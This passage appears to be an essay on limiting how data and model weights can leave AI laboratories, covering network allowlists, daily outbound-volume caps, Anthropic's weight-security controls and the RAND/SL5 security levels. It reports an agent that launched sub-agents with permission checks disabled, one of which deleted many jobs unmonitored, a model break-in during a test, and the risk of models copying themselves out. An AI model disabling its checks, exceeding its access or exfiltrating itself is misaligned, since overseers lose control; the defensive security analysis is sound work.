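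| Generated file | Blocking outside requests from the servers that process it (inference) | Limiting what the assistant can read (inference) | The vendor's logs, if it shares them (inference) |

Only six of the 18 entries are based on a fix or a test. Every entry in the last column is an inference, because researchers usually watched the server that received the data and didn't check whether the victim's own logs would have revealed the leak. Microsoft fixed the leak that used generated files, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell which control it used.

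Each control covers only its own route, so the laboratory has to work through the whole table for every zone where the features exist.

Connection allowlists, which Google introduced in Chrome 152, are a newer option for HTML previews. Chrome for Developers' *Connection allowlists* explains that a site can use one to limit all of a page's network connections. A CSP doesn't cover some of these, including DNS lookups made in advance and navigation to another page. Connection allowlists also block redirects unless the site's developer permits them.

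A laboratory could use this restriction in its own tools for displaying pages that agents write. It can't add the restriction to a vendor's site, because the site has to send the rule to the browser. The restriction probably wouldn't stop a permitted service from using its own servers to fetch outside addresses, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot.

### What laboratories have published

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it contains agents in its products. It released the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect and test it. The accounts of Cowork's proxy and the internal exercise are also credible because they describe failures that a company might prefer not to disclose.

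Those accounts concern customer products, so they don't show what rules apply to the clusters that hold Claude's weights. OpenAI gave a broader account of its research infrastructure in 2024. It said that it blocked outbound traffic except to listed destinations and required more than one person to approve access to stored weights. OpenAI may have changed these rules since then.

Outsiders can't check how long either company's internal allowlists are, how many exceptions staff have approved, or whether every machine follows the policy. A single error can matter a great deal, as the misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

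Companies have good reason not to publish their allowlists, since an attacker could search them for weak entries. An independent auditor could instead try forbidden connections from inside each zone and publish how many succeeded. That would give outsiders evidence of how well the controls work without revealing which sites the laboratory permits.

### The cost to researchers and agents

Separating web access from confidential files makes an agent less useful, because it can no longer combine the two. In one arrangement, an agent without any secrets searches the web and passes its findings to a second agent that has the secrets but no outside access. Hostile text could still reach the second agent through those findings, and Anthropic warns against trusting such text more because another agent supplied it. But even if the text hijacked the second agent, that agent would have no direct way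 to send the secrets out.

A search query can leak confidential details, so the searching agent would also have to work without them, and its results would sometimes be less relevant. For well-defined work, such as reading published papers, the laboratory could avoid much of this problem by storing a collection inside the laboratory.

The main drawback for staff is waiting for approvals. If it takes a week to get a site approved, people will look for ways around the rules, perhaps by moving work to a personal computer. Docker's sandbox lets an administrator permit a site for one sandbox without opening it to the others. A laboratory could quickly approve sites for individual sandboxes and remove them when the project ends, which would keep each list short.

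The strictest rules disrupt work least on the clusters, because training jobs don't browse the web. They mainly inconvenience engineers, who must bring in software and take out debugging data through approved channels, but this is minor compared with losing the weights.

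## Model weights and limits on outbound volume

An allowlist controls where data can go. A laboratory can also limit how much data leaves each day, which matters most for model weights.

### The size of a model

At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is roughly ten billion times the size of a 100-byte access key, so one small request can leak the key but not the whole model.

Suppose a laboratory allows at most C bytes per day to leave the zone that holds its weights. If the weights take up S bytes, moving them out takes at least S/C days. For 1 terabyte of weights and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, that is at least 100 days.

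The bound does not depend on which features carry the data or on the motive. Image loading, DNS lookups and routes that nobody has discovered yet all count towards the same daily total. Compression lowers S, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) discusses, so a laboratory should base its calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

A laboratory can also use the formula to choose its cap. If staff might need T days to notice and stop a theft, the cap has to be below S/T. With a terabyte of weights and a response time of 30 days, the cap has to be below about 33 gigabytes a day.

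### What the bound assumes

The cap has to cover every exit from the zone, including connections for backups, logs and remote maintenance. If the laboratory keeps copies of the weights in several zones, the relevant limit is the sum of their caps. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) recommend enforcing the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if a theft goes undetected. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

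The weights also have to stay in the zone, because a cap on a cluster's traffic does not protect a copy on someone's laptop. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, but expects this to become less common.

Someone also has to act on the alerts, because a cap only slows a thief, who will eventually get the whole model if nobody intervenes. Anthropic took more than six months to find the January 2026 break-in that one of its models committed during a test. That break-in happened outside Anthropic's own network, so it doesn't show how quickly staff would notice a theft of weights. But a delay that long would give a thief enough time to take the terabyte in the example.

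rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents was under automated monitoring, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. A theft of weights might not be noticed this way, because the originals would still be in place. A cap on outbound volume, enforced outside the machines, would still have limited how much such an agent could send out.

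### The cost of a low cap

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a volume limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the zone must send out. If a zone needed to send out a terabyte of answers and research results every day, the cap would have to be at least that high, and the minimum time needed to send out a one-terabyte model would fall to one day.

A laboratory can set a lower cap if it reduces its legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving data-intensive systems into the zone and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. This seems practical for a model that mostly writes text, but it would be harder for one that produces a lot of video.

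Training across several data centres is a more serious problem, because the sites may need to exchange far more data than the cap allows. The draft requires staff to use encrypted physical media to carry any data above the cap. It acknowledges that this could make such training infeasible and asks for other ideas. A laboratory that depends on distributed training would probably resist such a rule.

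*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends further restricting servers that answer users' questions, so that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. The network could then refuse implicit requests, since a request that a feature started by itself would have no matching question. This restriction doesn't limit the size of an answer, so the laboratory would still need the cap.

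### What a cap can't protect

Many research ideas, like passwords and keys, are small enough to fit within any cap that allows useful work. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, some techniques that improve AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND says a laboratory can keep weights in one place, whereas ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

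The SL5 draft expects some ideas to cross the boundary. A powerful model inside the protected zone could send out plans for experiments, which less capable models would carry out on the wider laboratory network. Those plans are protected because the wider network has no connection to the outside world. A company that adopted the cap on outbound volume without that isolation would leave its research plans exposed.

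A leaked credential, like the file links in Copilot Cowork, can lead to a larger theft by ordinary means. The cap slows a download made with a stolen login as much as any other transfer, but it doesn't protect copies of the weights stored outside it. The laboratory should also require a second person's approval to raise the cap, so that one stolen login can't remove it.

A thief may be able to use a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, and a limit on outbound volume would not have stopped the contractors, because they were getting ordinary answers from a model they weren't supposed to use. Anthropic cut off their access within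 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and applies them to the computing environments that hold weights. Many of the other new measures followed established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered these limits more unusual and experimental.

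Anthropic's stated reason for the limits was that the size of the weights can help the defender, as the calculation above shows. It hoped the limits would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. The work also had an immediate benefit, because engineers had to find out how data was leaving Anthropic's systems before they could limit it. A laboratory would gain from learning this even if it never reached a very low cap.

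In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls on weights. Its claim was modest. The limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights more time-consuming and easier to detect. Several of the other controls protect the assumptions behind the bound:

- Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter.
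- A second employee has to approve access to the weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

The last of these most directly addresses the stolen login. It is meant to make stolen credentials useless from an attacker's own computers, though an attacker who had already got into an approved location could presumably still use them.

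Anthropic's public accounts don't give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't work out the minimum time for a theft. They also can't tell how many exceptions there are. According to rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The bandwidth limit could be one of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. If a destination that the block still permits turns out to be unsafe, the cap on outbound volume limits the loss. Anthropic also reports that fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems containing weights, and that it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The risks it names include both the theft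 of weights and its own models breaking out of its systems.

The remaining step would be to cut the weights off from outside networks altogether. Anthropic raised this possibility in 2025, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a prototype from May to September to concentrate on broader security improvements. By 19 October, it had built test environments and measured how much they slowed work, but it had done little on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress since May, but a prototype doesn't protect the weights in use today.

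### RAND's security levels and SL5

In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced a scale for judging weight security. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The scale has five levels. A laboratory at Security Level 1 (SL1) can resist amateurs, and one at SL3 can resist criminal groups and some insiders. SL5 is for a laboratory that a leading state has made a top-priority target.

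These levels are separate from Anthropic's, despite the similar names. ASL-3 is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. Its scope excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and "sophisticated insiders", who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. A bandwidth cap might well slow those attackers too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its overall security would stop them.

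The SL5 draft of March 2026 is more demanding. It plans for attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in small isolated zones, each in a single building, inside a larger network that has no outside connections. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures specific to misaligned models, on the grounds that defences against states largely cover the same risks. That reasoning is convincing for the bandwidth limit, but less so for rules about who may approve a change if the laboratory has given that job to an agent.

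The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, partly because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to produce. One of the main uses it gives for SL5 is protecting a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and its target for a broad hardening of its internal systems is 1 July 2027. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner. Without one, the models that most need SL5 could arrive a year or more before it is available.

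### What laboratories disclose, and their critics

Laboratories are hard to compare because their security levels aren't public, as the speaker in *Security* notes. OpenAI's 2024 account of its infrastructure is older and much less detailed than Anthropic's recent documents. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, so people at those companies know about volume limits. But the draft says contributors don't necessarily endorse its contents, and an acknowledgement isn't evidence that either company has installed a cap.

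According to rud.is, Anthropic says neither it nor any other leading developer can currently stop the most capable state attackers. It expects this to get harder as it uses more data centres with uneven security. Thieves will also have more reason to take the weights as companies make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through normal access.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* already criticised the dependence on other companies' data centres in 2025, arguing that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, but the post doubts that it could resist spies at those companies. This matters for the bound because Anthropic's cap may not cover network exits that another company owns.

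Anthropic's deputy head of security left a note on the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The author found the note hard to interpret but, after further discussion, concluded that Anthropic probably counts hosting companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, a group ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic probably also thinks a hosting company would be very likely to get caught. The author considers the definition a stretch but "not wholly inconsistent". Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, which helps more against a dishonest technician than against a company acting as a whole.

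Better chips could reduce this dependence by keeping weights encrypted until they reach the processor. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even from someone who controls the surrounding computer or attacks the hardware. They report that current commercial chips don't meet this standard, and that manufacturers don't design them to withstand physical attacks.

Other critics worry more about the models themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems, and rejects its argument that the harm would probably be contained if one did. METR also raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring in its review. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which internal systems a compromised model could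 reach.

Anthropic could answer part of this criticism by stating the minimum number of days it would take to transfer out a full copy of its weights, and letting an outside auditor check the figure. An attacker would learn little from the figure, and other laboratories could do the same.
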